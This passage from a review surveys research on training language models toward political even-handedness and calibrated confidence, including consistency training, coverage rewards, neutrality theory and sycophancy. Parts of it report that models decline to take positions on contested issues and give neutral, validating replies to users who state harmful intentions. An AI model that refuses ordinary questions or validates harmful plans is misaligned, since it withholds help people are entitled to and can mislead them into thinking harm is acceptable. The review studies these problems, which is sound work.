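- respect traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive views;
- present objective data on topics that might involve biases, without pushing people to change their minds.

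Some of these traits are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's other aims. A campaign could use almost any good persuasive essay, yet Anthropic also wants Claude to make the best case for most viewpoints on request. Its Paired Prompts test also counts declining as a refusal. The last trait is riskier, because a model that avoids correcting a false belief about vaccines comes close to false balance. Anthropic also wants Claude to be accurate, but the published traits don't specify which aim takes priority.

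Character training changes the model itself. On Claude.ai, Anthropic also instructs Claude through the system prompt to avoid unsolicited political opinions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and describe each side's views in a way that side would recognise. The company can change these instructions without retraining Claude, but they work only where the prompt is present, and businesses that use Claude through its programming interface (API) don't have to adopt them. Anthropic acknowledges that this method is not foolproof.

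Outsiders can't tell how much character training contributes to Claude's even-handedness. Anthropic calls the process experimental, regularly revises the traits, and doesn't compare Claude with and without them in its post. *Character training induces motivation clarification*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the exact details of both the original and current versions of the process are unknown.

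In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built a public version of character training that differs from Anthropic's in several ways. They wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each persona. A larger model answered prompts with those statements in its system prompt, and the model being trained answered without them. They then used DPO to train the second model to prefer the larger model's answers. The trained model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, which were used for supervised fine-tuning.

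Researchers trained three small open models on 11 personas, including sarcastic, loving and nonchalant ones. The trained personas held up better than system-prompt personas against prompts designed to break them. A trained habit of balance might therefore be harder to override than an instruction to be balanced, but the researchers didn't test this because none of the personas was politically balanced. The nonchalant persona came closest to calm, reminding users that most things aren't a big deal. Under OpenAI's criteria, that might count as dismissing an angry user's viewpoint.

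Maiya and colleagues also emphasise that character training changes how a model answers more than what it says. In their example, every persona declines to say where to buy steroids, but one jokes about it and another gently suggests healthier approaches. Making an answer on the minimum wage balanced, by contrast, requires changing its content, because the model has to include the other side's arguments.

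### Equal treatment of opposing sides

A grader that sees one answer at a time can miss a slant that shows only when answers are compared. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.5 wrote a ten-point critique when they asked it to criticise Christianity. When they asked it to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and criticised particular laws and extremist movements instead. Either answer is defensible alone, but Phan and colleagues call such differences covert political bias. They consider inconsistent treatment biased, but not strong opinions in themselves.

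Sentiment consistency measures how evenly a model's framing and rhetoric treat a pair of opposing topics. Helpfulness consistency measures how directly and fully the model does what each prompt asks. Despite its name, helpfulness consistency averages scores for individual answers, so a model that is equally unhelpful to both sides, for example because it hedges everything, scores badly.

The training prompts come from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. A language model narrowed the list from about 1,000 topics to about 500 with a clear left-right divide in US or Western politics. Half of the 1,000 prompts ask how good or how bad a particular position, policy or figure is. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rates the helpfulness of these answers, and the reward runs from −4 for the least helpful to 2 for the most.

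The other 500 prompts have the form "Tell me about [topic]". For each topic, Gemini writes two reference answers that look neutral but covertly lean left or right. It then places the trained model's answer on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right), with 3 as the balanced midpoint, and separately rates its helpfulness. The program converts both ratings to points and multiplies them:

| | Strong slant (1 or 5) | Slight slant (2 or 4) | Balanced (3) |
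|---|---|---|---|
| Unusable answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fence-sitting | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Substantive answer | 3 | 6 | 12 |

An evasive but balanced answer gets a lower reward than a substantive answer with a slight slant, but a higher one than a substantive answer with a strong slant. Evasion is therefore a poor strategy for a model that can give substantive answers with little slant. The training never compares the model's answers to opposing prompts with each other, so any symmetry between them has to come from the midpoint between the reference answers and from rewarding help for either side on the same scale.

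Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO and tested it on 50 pairs, such as socialism and capitalism or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. GPT-5.5 scored the answers.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
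| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with Anthropic's system prompt | 50.8% | 52.4% |

The improvement is large, but 61.5% is still far from even treatment. The judge rates each pair as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. If those ratings are evenly spaced on the percentage scale, the judge found some bias in at least 38% of the trained model's pairs.

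The comparison with commercial models also makes the method look better than it is, because some test prompts have the same wording as the training prompts. The trained model's sentiment score was 62.8% on "Tell me how good [topic] is" and its variants, compared with 44.8% for the best commercial model. On requests to argue a point, the trained model scored 60.5%, below Grok 4.1 Fast at 71.0%.

Anthropic's Paired Prompts test is better evidence because its prompts differ substantially from the training ones. On this test, training raised Qwen's even-handedness from 82% to 98%, compared with 90% for both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Qwen's refusals fell from 4% to none. Training also shifted Qwen's answers when it had to choose between policies, although it had not targeted those choices. On a scale derived from US politicians, where Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at +9.5, Qwen moved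 from −8.1 to −5.0, which is closer to the centre but still on the Democratic side.

The system prompt raised Claude's sentiment score and lowered its helpfulness score by about the same amount. Phan and colleagues conclude that prompting alone does not remove covert bias. They trained only Qwen, so they didn't test whether training would have worked better for Claude.

Claude's lower helpfulness score also reflects a difference between the helpfulness judge's standards and Anthropic's. The judge marks down caveats, moralising and presenting both sides when the user asked for one. Anthropic's traits for Claude include providing different perspectives on controversial subjects. If a user writes "Tell me how bad capitalism is", a model that adds the case for capitalism fits those traits but gets a lower helpfulness score. Claude 3 Opus, from the first Claude generation with character training,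 had the highest sentiment score of any commercial model tested without an added system prompt (48.6%) and the lowest helpfulness score (24.4%). These scores are consistent with an effect of character training, although other parts of the model's training could also explain them.

If the reference answers are lopsided, their midpoint will be too, and the model will learn to treat that midpoint as balanced. Phan and colleagues checked for this before choosing Gemini to write the reference answers. When GPT-5.5 wrote them, 55% of the pairs differed only slightly or not at all, so those pairs were useless as opposite ends of a scale.

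A midpoint can also be wrong. There is some protection on settled questions, because the instructions for the reference answers rule out incorrect claims and the judge's list of manipulation techniques includes false balance. On policy disputes, Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the midpoint may not be where people would agree. They suggest developers could instead aim for the preferences of a citizens' assembly, a small group of randomly selected citizens who deliberate and recommend policy.

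### Coverage of viewpoints

Many disputes have more than two sides. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) reward a model for covering as many reasonable views as it can. "Overton" refers to the Overton window, the range of views that a society finds acceptable at a given time.

Their data come from ValuePrism, a collection of 218,000 social situations with viewpoints that a language model generated and people reviewed. Fu and colleagues removed near-duplicates and added viewpoints until every situation had at least five. They first use supervised fine-tuning to teach the model a fixed format, in which it lists the perspectives and then summarises them for the user. Reinforcement learning then scores the list:

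$$R = 1.5 \times \frac{\text{reference views matched}}{\text{reference views}} + 0.3 \times \frac{\text{distinct views listed}}{\text{views listed}} + \text{format}$$

The format term is worth up to 0.2, and in practice the other two terms rise in steps up to their maximum. Suppose the reference list has ten views and the model lists six, two of which are nearly the same. If five match the references, a well-formatted answer earns 1.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 5/6 + 0.2 = 1.2.

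A small model matches listed views to reference views by similarity in meaning. It pairs two views only if each is the other's closest match and their similarity exceeds a threshold, then removes both from further matching. This rule prevents several listed views from matching the same reference. On questions with five reference views, a 3-billion-parameter model's coverage score was 54.6 when trained with the rule and 39.4 without it.

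The term for distinct views stops the model from padding its answers. When Fu and colleagues left it out, the answers kept getting longer after about 20 training steps, but coverage was no better (53.9). When they gave the term the same weight as coverage, the coverage score fell to 43.7.

The table compares trained models, which were not asked for several perspectives, with models that Fu and colleagues explicitly asked for them. In the researchers' own test, a separate language model rates how strongly the answers imply the reference views, on a scale from 0 to 100. OP-Bench, another team's benchmark, scores answers from 0 to 1 on how well they represent different views.

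| Model | Researchers' own test | OP-Bench, political questions | OP-Bench, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B, asked | 21.2 | 0.343 | 0.394 |
| Llama3.2-3B, trained | 45.6 | 0.387 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3-8B, asked | 27.3 | 0.265 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 47.2 | 0.363 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, asked | 39.2 | 0.376 | 0.441 |

The trained Qwen model clearly beat GPT-5.4 on the researchers' own test, but the test's reference views come from the same dataset as the Qwen model's training data. GPT-5.4 did slightly better on OP-Bench. It is safer to conclude that training brought small models close to a much larger model on a task that the larger model had to be prompted to do.

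Coverage is also a loose definition of balance. An answer can match a view by mentioning it briefly, so the reward doesn't require equal space or equally strong arguments. The reward also doesn't discourage false balance, because adding a fringe view leaves the share of matched references unchanged and doesn't lower the share of distinct views as long as it differs from the others listed.

The rest of the method depends on the reference list. If the list omits a minority's view, the model gets no credit for including that view in its answer. Fu and colleagues call the references human perspectives, although a language model wrote the original versions, and they acknowledge that the references may favour the values of majority groups.

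### Labels for slanted training data

A developer may have only slanted answers to train on, for example because the people who wrote or rated them lean one way. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, test whether it helps to tell the model about the slant. Each training prompt has a label describing the perspective of whoever will judge the answer. After training, the developer uses a new label that describes an unbiased judge, hoping the model has learned what the labels mean.

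For their experiment on politics, Harris and colleagues generated 3,240 pairs of opposing prompts, using six pairs of stances in each of 60 categories and nine types of request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote answers in four editorial profiles, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, giving good answers to requests that suited the profile and weak ones to requests that didn't. The researchers then fine-tuned three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one with no labels, one with the correct labels, and one with randomly shuffled labels. The shuffled version tests whether any gain comes merely from the extra text in the prompt.

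Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the models' answers to Anthropic's Paired Prompts, which were not in the training data. The training was repeated with five random seeds.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Even-handedness | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Slanted data, no labels | 49.8% | 3.8% |
| Slanted data, shuffled labels | 49.4% | 3.5% |
| Slanted data, correct labels | 64.8% | 0.5% |
| No fine-tuning | 82.0% | 8.7% |

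Shuffled labels made almost no difference, so the 15-point gain must come from the link between each label and its answers. But the model never trained on the slanted data scored highest. Fine-tuning without labels lowered even-handedness by 32 points, and correct labels prevented a little under half of that loss. The method limits the damage from slanted data, but the experiment gives developers no reason to use such data if they can avoid it.

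The grader and the model that wrote the training answers are both Claude models, so the grader may have favoured a familiar style. Harris and colleagues therefore treat the result only as an indication of the effect's direction. They also found that the trained model's answers followed whatever label they gave it, so anyone who controls the label could use the same model to produce slanted answers.

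### One question under each signal

Suppose a user asks, "Should the government adopt a $20 minimum wage?", and a model produces these four answers, shortened here:

- **Evasive:** This is a complex issue, and people see it differently.
- **One-sided:** No. It would price inexperienced workers out of jobs.
- **Two-sided:** Supporters point to higher pay for low-wage workers. Opponents expect employers to hire fewer inexperienced ones.
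- **Five views:** The two-sided answer, plus the concerns of small firms with thin profits, customers who would pay higher prices, and regions where living costs are low.

The scores below come from applying each signal by hand. The coverage scores are based on the assumption that the reference list contains exactly the five views in the last answer, and they leave out the smaller terms for distinct views and format.

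| Answer | Likely rank under Anthropic's traits | Consistency reward (maximum 12) | Coverage reward (maximum 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasive | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| One-sided | 4 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Two-sided | 1 | 12 | 0.6 |
| Five views | 2 | 6 | 1.5 |

The answer with five views gets full marks for coverage, even though four of them are objections to the policy. A judge looking for slant would probably notice this imbalance, so the table gives the answer the consistency reward for a slight slant. A longer list of arguments in favour would change both results, so they depend heavily on who compiles the list.

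The ranking also changes with the request. If the user writes "Tell me how bad a $20 minimum wage is", consistency training uses the helpfulness reward, and a fuller version of the one-sided answer would score highest. Under Harris and colleagues' method, the result depends on the label. With a conservative label, the model learns to reproduce something like the one-sided answer, and the developer has to hope that the unbiased label will produce the two-sided one.

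### Whether a model can be neutral at all

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no method can make a model fully neutral. Drawing partly on political philosophy, they argue that neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which are themselves political. They add that there is no neutral point between left and right, because moderate views are also a position, and that staying out of a dispute tends to help the stronger side.

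They add that nobody could confirm neutrality if a model achieved it, because evaluators can't foresee all the consequences of an answer or fully discern the intentions of whoever shaped it. Neutrality also faces technical obstacles, since training data and human raters carry biases. A model's answers also vary from one sample to the next, so even a model that is neutral on average can give a biased answer in a particular conversation.

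The point about moderates applies directly to consistency training, which defines balance as a midpoint. But the argument doesn't make all answers equally biased. Fisher and colleagues themselves borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that neutrality can be a matter of degree. They also accept that a narrower kind may be possible for people who already share values such as tolerance, so the word "impossible" depends partly on how strict a definition one chooses. They propose eight ways to approximate neutrality:

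| Approach | What it involves | A main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declining to answer | Withholds information people may need |
| Avoidance | Giving related facts without answering the question | Can confuse users or imply a position |
| Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable views | Long answers, and disputes over what is reasonable |
| Output transparency | Labelling a biased answer as biased | The answer can still influence people |
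| Uniform neutrality | Treating users and political topics alike | Less room to suit the individual user |
| Reflective neutrality | Matching each user's own bias | Reinforces what users already believe |
| System transparency | Documenting a model's overall biases | Does not remove them |
| Neutrality through diversity | Having many models with different biases | Contradictory answers and information overload |

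Anthropic's traits and Fu and colleagues' coverage reward are both meant to produce reasonable pluralism, while consistency training is closer to uniform neutrality. Developers have to choose among these approaches for different questions, and Fisher and colleagues suggest a decision tree for this. In their tests, GPT-4o presented several views on 99.3% of questions about political opinions, as they wanted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also presented several views on 68.8% of questions about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, where they wanted a direct answer. Fisher and colleagues chose the desired behaviour themselves, so Claude's result reflects a disagreement about which questions are settled as much as a fault in the model.

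Because some bias will remain, Fisher and colleagues also propose a "political nutrition label" for AI systems. It would describe a model's leanings on separate dimensions, such as economic and social issues, along with possible sources of bias in its training data and among the people who built and rated it. Different countries would need different labels. They leave open whether governments, companies or users should decide what goes on the labels.

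## Does the training carry over to topics it did not cover?

A developer can train a model on only a tiny share of the questions that people will ask it. Phan and colleagues used about 500 controversial topics to teach balance, and Damani and colleagues used 20,000 factual questions to teach calibration. Such training is useful only if it carries over to other questions, which could mean any of the following:

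- to new factual tasks, for example from trivia to medical exams;
- to new political topics, for example from crime to the economy;
- to new forms of prompt, for example from a bare question to one that comes with documents;
- from factual calibration to contested questions, so that a model trained on trivia also hedges appropriately about the minimum wage.

Success in one of these doesn't guarantee success in another, and the evidence is much better for factual tasks than for the rest.

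### New factual tasks

Damani and colleagues trained a model on HotpotQA with RLCR, which rewards accurate confidence as well as right answers, then tested it on six other datasets without further training. The table compares its ECE with that of the untrained model, a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and that same model with a separate classifier that predicts whether its answers are right.

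| Test | RLCR accuracy | Untrained | Ordinary RL | Ordinary RL with classifier | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (training task) | 62.1% | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 41.5% | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.3% | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
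| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Average of the six new tests | 56.2% | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

On average, RLCR halved the untrained model's error on the new tests, but the remaining error was still seven times RLCR's error on HotpotQA. The improvement was large on TriviaQA and very small on GSM8K. On CommonsenseQA, RLCR did worse than every other method in the table. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which had lowered the error on HotpotQA, raised it slightly on the new tests.

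Damani and colleagues attribute ordinary reinforcement learning's good score on CommonsenseQA to coincidence. The model trained that way states a confidence of 85 to 100% on everything, and it happens to get about 90% of this test right. This is a fair point about that model, but it doesn't explain RLCR's error of 0.30.

The RLCR model seems to have learned a level of confidence that suited its training questions, and to adjust it too little when new questions are much easier or harder. It was right 91.3% of the time on CommonsenseQA, so it can't have overstated its confidence by more than 8.7 points on average, and most of its calibration error there must come from stating too little confidence. On SimpleQA it was right only 12.1% of the time, so most of the error must come from stating too much. If all the errors on each test ran in the same direction, its average confidence was about 61%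 on CommonsenseQA and 46% on SimpleQA, a difference of only about 15 points, while its accuracy differed by 79 points.

The model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones within a dataset carried over better, with an AUROC of 0.69 on HotpotQA and an average of 0.68 on the new tests. A developer with a few hundred questions with known answers from a new subject could correct the level of confidence and keep the model's ranking of its answers. Contested questions don't come with answers that would allow this correction.

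When Damani and colleagues used RLCR to train a model on mathematics, its calibration also improved on other tasks. Its average ECE on five other datasets was 0.25, compared with 0.45 for the untrained model. A version that began with supervised fine-tuning reached 0.18, but its accuracy on those datasets fell from 47.8% to 43.8%. This version often worked out the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field, apparently because of its training on mathematics problems. Adding a one-line warning against this to the prompt raised its accuracy to 49.8% and its ECE to 0.21.

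Rewarding Doubt, which rewards only the stated confidence, also had uneven results. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained a Llama model on TriviaQA and tested it on two multiple-choice datasets, MedQA (medical exams) and CommonsenseQA.

| | Untrained: ECE | AUROC | Rewarding Doubt: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (training task) | 0.346 | 0.586 | 0.023 | 0.859 |
| MedQA | 0.448 | 0.508 | 0.115 | 0.665 |
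| CommonsenseQA | 0.282 | 0.543 | 0.293 | 0.639 |

The training clearly helped on MedQA. On CommonsenseQA it improved the ranking of answers but not the calibration error. Two tests with mixed results are not enough to support the paper's suggestion that a "general confidence awareness" emerges. The training also carried over to a different answer format. On questions that require a list, a model trained to give a single answer had an expected calibration error of 0.178, compared with 0.532 for the untrained model and 0.106 for a model trained on such lists.

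Good results on the training task are weak evidence of transfer. Bani-Harouni and colleagues also tested a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether its answer is right. On TriviaQA, the training task, the probe was slightly better calibrated than Rewarding Doubt, with an ECE of 0.019. Its ECE was 0.210 on MedQA and 0.482 on CommonsenseQA, far worse than the untrained model's stated confidence.

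The difficulty of the training questions is one likely cause. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) trained probes on easy questions, which the models answered correctly more than 90% of the time, and tested them on hard ones. A probe trained on few wrong answers learns to predict that the model is right almost every time. Llama-3.1-8B got only 24.7% of the hard science questions in GPQA right, and its probe had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.551.

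Their remedy is to make the model worse while the probe learns. In one version, they used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, so that the model made more mistakes on the easy questions. When they then applied the probe to the intact model, the ECE on GPQA fell to 0.179, and the Brier score improved in 11 of 12 comparisons across three models and two hard datasets. Dropout made the probe more cautious but not reliably better at spotting mistakes, since the AUROC fell in half of those comparisons. On a test of easy science questions, it also raised Llama's ECE from 0.054 to 0.199.

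Hager and colleagues' results suggest that developers should include questions of widely varying difficulty in the training data. But they tested probes, so their results don't show how training would affect the confidence a model states in its answers. Damani and colleagues also expect more diverse training data to help. The steady results of RLMF fit that expectation, since its initial fine-tuning covered every test task.

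### New political topics

Training on one political topic can change a model's answers on others. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, using about 6,000 questions on crime, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science. Each question has a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. They fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on right-leaning answers about one topic at a time, then used GPT-4o mini to label the models' answers on every topic as left (−1) or right (+1).

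The models moved to the right on the other topics too. To explain why, Zhang and colleagues looked for the neurons involved. A neuron here is a single unit in the network that produces a number, its activation, for every token. Their procedure has four steps:

1. For each topic, fine-tune a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of the same model.
2. Run both versions on the same text and measure how much each neuron's activation differs between them.
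3. Select the neurons with the largest differences, about 5% of those examined.
4. Call a neuron "general" if it is selected for all six topics, and "topic-specific" if it is selected for a topic but isn't general.

General neurons made up about 4.35% of the total and topic-specific ones about 0.65%, so fine-tuning on different topics mostly affected the same neurons. The researchers also copied activations from a right-leaning version of the model into the original while it wrote its answers. Copying the general neurons' activations moved its answers to the right on all topics, while copying the topic-specific neurons' activations mainly affected answers on that topic.

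This is good evidence that the general neurons account for much of the change carrying over from one topic to another. It is less certain that they represent political stance, because the researchers selected the neurons that differed most between the two versions, and those versions may also differ in tone or style. A comparison with fine-tuning on two non-political styles would help separate these possibilities.

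The remedy, InhibitFT, freezes only the general neurons during fine-tuning. The table shows the spillover for Llama-3.1-8B, measured as the root-mean-square shift in stance on the topics left out of training. Stances run from −1 to +1, so the largest possible shift is 2.

| Training topic | Ordinary fine-tuning | General neurons frozen | Random neurons frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.847 | 0.433 | 0.907 |
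| Race | 0.517 | 0.278 | 0.717 |
| Economy | 0.682 | 0.439 | 0.717 |
| Immigration | 0.679 | 0.479 | 0.691 |
| Gender | 0.499 | 0.396 | 0.514 |
| Science | 0.547 | 0.505 | 0.577 |
| Average | 0.629 | 0.422 | 0.687 |

Freezing random neurons didn't help, so the choice of neurons matters. Zhang and colleagues report a reduction of about 20%, which matches the absolute drop in the average, 0.21 points. Relative to the original spillover, the reduction is about a third, and for science the spillover barely fell. Freezing more neurons brought no further benefit, and the spillover rose again when the researchers froze 25% of them.

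These results concern slant and are only indirect evidence about balance. The grader had to choose between "left" and "right", so it could not record a balanced answer. The printed prompt also includes an instruction for the model to answer from "a leaning perspective", which discourages balanced answers.

There is some reason to expect balance to spread similarly. People's views on different topics tend to go together, so a model trained on conservative answers about crime may learn to write like a conservative, with matching views on the economy. Training on balanced answers about crime could likewise teach it to write like an encyclopaedia or a debate moderator. But a balanced answer also needs good arguments from each side, and a model may be able to give these for crime but not for a less familiar dispute. If balance does spread through the general neurons, freezing them would also block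 the transfer a developer wants.

Phan and colleagues came closer to testing this directly. Their consistency training also made Qwen more even-handed on Anthropic's Paired Prompts, which differ in form from the training prompts. The topics were probably less new, since the training list of controversial issues likely includes many of the same subjects. A cleaner test would be to train a model on balanced answers about five of Zhang and colleagues' topics and then grade the balance of its answers on the sixth.

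### New forms of prompt

A model can also treat a familiar topic differently when the prompt changes. OpenAI's models, for example, showed more bias on charged questions than on neutral ones. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) found in *MILLSTONE* that adding documents to a neutral question can also affect how Claude Opus 4 responds.

The researchers took 107 disputed issues from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, along with about 1,000 human-written arguments. Models had to choose between two positions on each issue, first without arguments and then with various mixtures of arguments for and against. Five models were tested on all the issues, and four others on the ten on which the first five disagreed most. To reduce the influence of wording and chance, they phrased each question in six neutral ways and asked each version 15 times.

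When the prompt included no arguments, Claude Opus 4 often declined to choose. It declined in 83.3% of its answers on gun control, 74.4% on reparations for slavery, 68.9% on sanctuary cities and 37.8% on abortion. On 19 issues it declined more than 30% of the time, while the other models declined in 0.2% of cases on average. It stopped declining when the prompt included arguments, even if there were equally many for each side.

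Triedman and Shmatikov suspect that Anthropic trained the model to decline questions about its political views. If so, the training worked when a question was asked alone but failed when the same question came with reading material. The model may also have treated a request for a position after several arguments as a request to pick the better-argued side, rather than to give a political opinion. A user who sees only the chosen position can't tell which of the two it is.

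The test measures whether a model declines to choose between two positions, not whether it hedges. A program searched each reply for one of the positions and recorded anything else as "Other", so a careful answer that set out both sides could have counted as declining. The experiment also doesn't show how Claude would have answered if the prompt had let it discuss the issue freely.

The result matters because chat products with web search routinely give the model documents to read. Those documents can also determine which side it takes. Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to remove historic statues when it was given no arguments. It supported removal every time when given only arguments in favour, and opposed it 97.2% of the time when given only arguments against. Tests of balance that use short prompts without documents, such as Paired Prompts, would miss this effect.

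Anthropic has released several versions of Opus since Claude Opus 4, so that model's refusals in 2025 are weak evidence about current models. An evaluator could easily repeat the comparison by running the same contested questions with and without search results and grading the full answers for balance.

### From factual calibration to contested questions

Damani and colleagues, Bani-Harouni and colleagues, and Hager and colleagues all tested their methods on questions with known answers. Their results don't show whether a model trained to express uncertainty about its trivia answers will also express suitable uncertainty about the effects of a $20 minimum wage.

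It might, because calibration training may teach a model to lower its confidence when the texts it learned from contradict one another, as they do on the minimum wage. The AUROC results show that some ability to recognise doubtful answers carries over between factual subjects.

One finding is evidence against carryover. Hager and colleagues distinguish uncertainty caused by a model's lack of knowledge from uncertainty in the question itself, as when a question is ambiguous or unanswerable. Probes trained on the second kind of question did not get better at detecting a lack of knowledge. The experiment did not test the reverse, which is what matters here, and an ambiguous question is not the same as a contested one. Still, the result suggests that a model may represent "I don't know this" and "this has no single answer" differently, in which case training on trivia may improve only the first.

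Models can be very consistent on contested questions. In Triedman and Shmatikov's tests without arguments, a model chose the same side at least 95% of the time in 222 of 575 combinations of model and issue, though some of the issues are minor, such as whether golf is a sport. On trivia, a model's consistency is often a sign that it is right. If calibration training teaches a model to rely on that sign, it could make the model more confident on contested issues where it consistently chooses one side.

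An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would train three versions of one open model on the same factual questions, none of them about policy. The first would receive a reward for calibration, such as RLCR's, and the second a reward only for correct answers. The third would learn to hedge its answers at random, to control for the effect of a cautious tone. All three versions and the original model would then answer new policy questions, including settled questions, forecasts that will resolve within about a year, open empirical questions and disputes of values.

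The researchers could score the forecasts with the Brier score once the outcomes are known. On open empirical questions, they could check whether the model is less confident than on settled questions of similar length and wording. They could also check whether its confidences are consistent with one another, which needs no answer key. Damani and colleagues did this for factual questions by sampling several answers and adding up the model's average confidence in each distinct one. If only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 100%. RLCR's totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but above 100% on unfamiliar datasets, so the model was sometimes confident in contradictory answers. A model that is 70% sure in one sample that past minimum-wage increases cost jobs, and 70% sure in the next that they didn't, would have the same problem.

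For disputes of values, the researchers would instead grade whether the model separates facts from values and sets out the competing positions. They should also run every question without asking for a confidence score, because RLCR models learn to fill in a confidence field, and a user who asks about the minimum wage in an ordinary conversation won't provide one.

The training would have carried over if the calibrated model hedged more than the others on contested questions but not on settled ones. If it hedged more on both, it would have learned mainly a cautious tone, and the random-hedging control should show a similar pattern. If it hedged only when asked for a number, the training would help little in ordinary conversation.

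The training would take little compute, since each run by Bani-Harouni and colleagues took seven days on a single graphics processor. The test questions would need more care, because the researchers would have to decide in advance which ones are settled, preferably with help from experts who disagree about the policies.

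## When does trained hedging mislead?

If training in hedging or neutrality carries over to new topics, it can also affect conversations where hedging or neutrality does harm. Someone who describes a plan to hurt another person may take a neutral answer as permission. A model that readily concedes points may give up correct ones, and a model that treats every dispute evenly will do so even when the evidence has settled the question.

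### Neutral answers to harmful plans

Chat models side with people who ask for personal advice more often than other people would. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues call this social sycophancy in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026). They built a model called DPO-Neutral to test an obvious remedy, which is to train the model to take no side.

A grader model labels each answer as explicitly endorsing, implicitly endorsing, neutral towards, or critical of what the user did or plans to do. DPO then trains Qwen3-8B to prefer answers labelled neutral to answers with any other label. Training uses only the label, so it can favour "I'm sorry you're going through this" as much as a careful account of everyone's interests.

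DPO-Neutral took an explicit position in 7.8% of its answers to 1,000 ordinary requests for advice and in 0.6% of its answers to 1,000 statements of intent to cause harm. The rest of its answers were neutral or endorsed the user only by implication.

In one test prompt, a user admits to cheating on a girlfriend. DPO-Neutral replied that the user's feelings were valid and that the situation "doesn't define your worth as a person", but did not address the cheating. When responding to harmful statements, DPO-Neutral accepted the user's framing and validated the user's emotions significantly more often than a model trained with the researchers' own method. The researchers cite earlier work to argue that users can read such answers as approval, but they didn't show these answers to any users.

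Their own method, pluralistic preference optimisation (PlurPO), has the model consider the other people involved:

1. The model lists the people whom the user's action could affect and keeps the three most relevant. For a user who wants AI to write their conference reviews, it picked the authors of the papers, the organiser responsible for the reviews, and the user's partner.
2. It writes ten answers. Some respond to the original message, some take the perspective of an affected person, and some respond to a version of the story retold from another point of view.
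3. A frozen copy of the model judges whether each of the three people, and the user, would find the answer acceptable.
4. A variant of DPO trains the model to prefer answers that everyone accepts to answers that at least one person vetoes.

Because a single veto is enough, a majority can't outvote the one person whom the advice would hurt.

The main measure is the share of explicit positions that endorse the user. On the harmful statements, this share was 52.3% for the untrained model and 2.8% after PlurPO. The measure excludes answers with no explicit position, so the last two rows of the table show the results as shares of all answers.

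| Answers to statements of harmful intent | Untrained | DPO-Neutral | PlurPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take an explicit position | 15.7% | 0.6% | 85.5% |
| Explicitly endorse the user | 8.2% | at most 0.6% | 2.4% |
| Criticise the user | 7.5% | at most 0.6% | 83.1% |

DPO-Neutral explicitly endorsed the fewest harmful plans, but it almost never objected to them. An evaluator who counted only endorsements would rank it first and miss this fault.

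On ordinary requests for advice, the target was the rate at which people endorse the user, about half. The untrained model's rate was 82.6% and PlurPO's was 48.9%. The match is partly due to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues having tuned the number of training rounds and other settings on separate advice questions to come close to the human rate. The rate fell with every round, from 83% to 70% to 45%, so further training would probably have made the model harsher than people are.

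Another test used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a conflict. After PlurPO training, the model cleared 34.1% of the users who were at fault, down from 75.0%, but it blamed innocent users more often than the untrained model did.

These results don't discredit every kind of balance, because DPO-Neutral was rewarded for earning a label, not for substance. The consistency reward that Phan and colleagues used gives a balanced but evasive answer only a third of the points it gives a balanced, substantive one. The type of question matters too. Someone who asks whether a $20 minimum wage is worth its costs hasn't described a plan to hurt anyone, so there is no harmful plan for the model to challenge when it withholds its verdict.

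### Giving way under pushback

In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented a report at COP31, the UN climate conference in Antalya, on how AI models answer questions about climate. *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) reports that the researchers tested up to 33 models on nine datasets, in 13 languages, and on 656 questions about climate policy.

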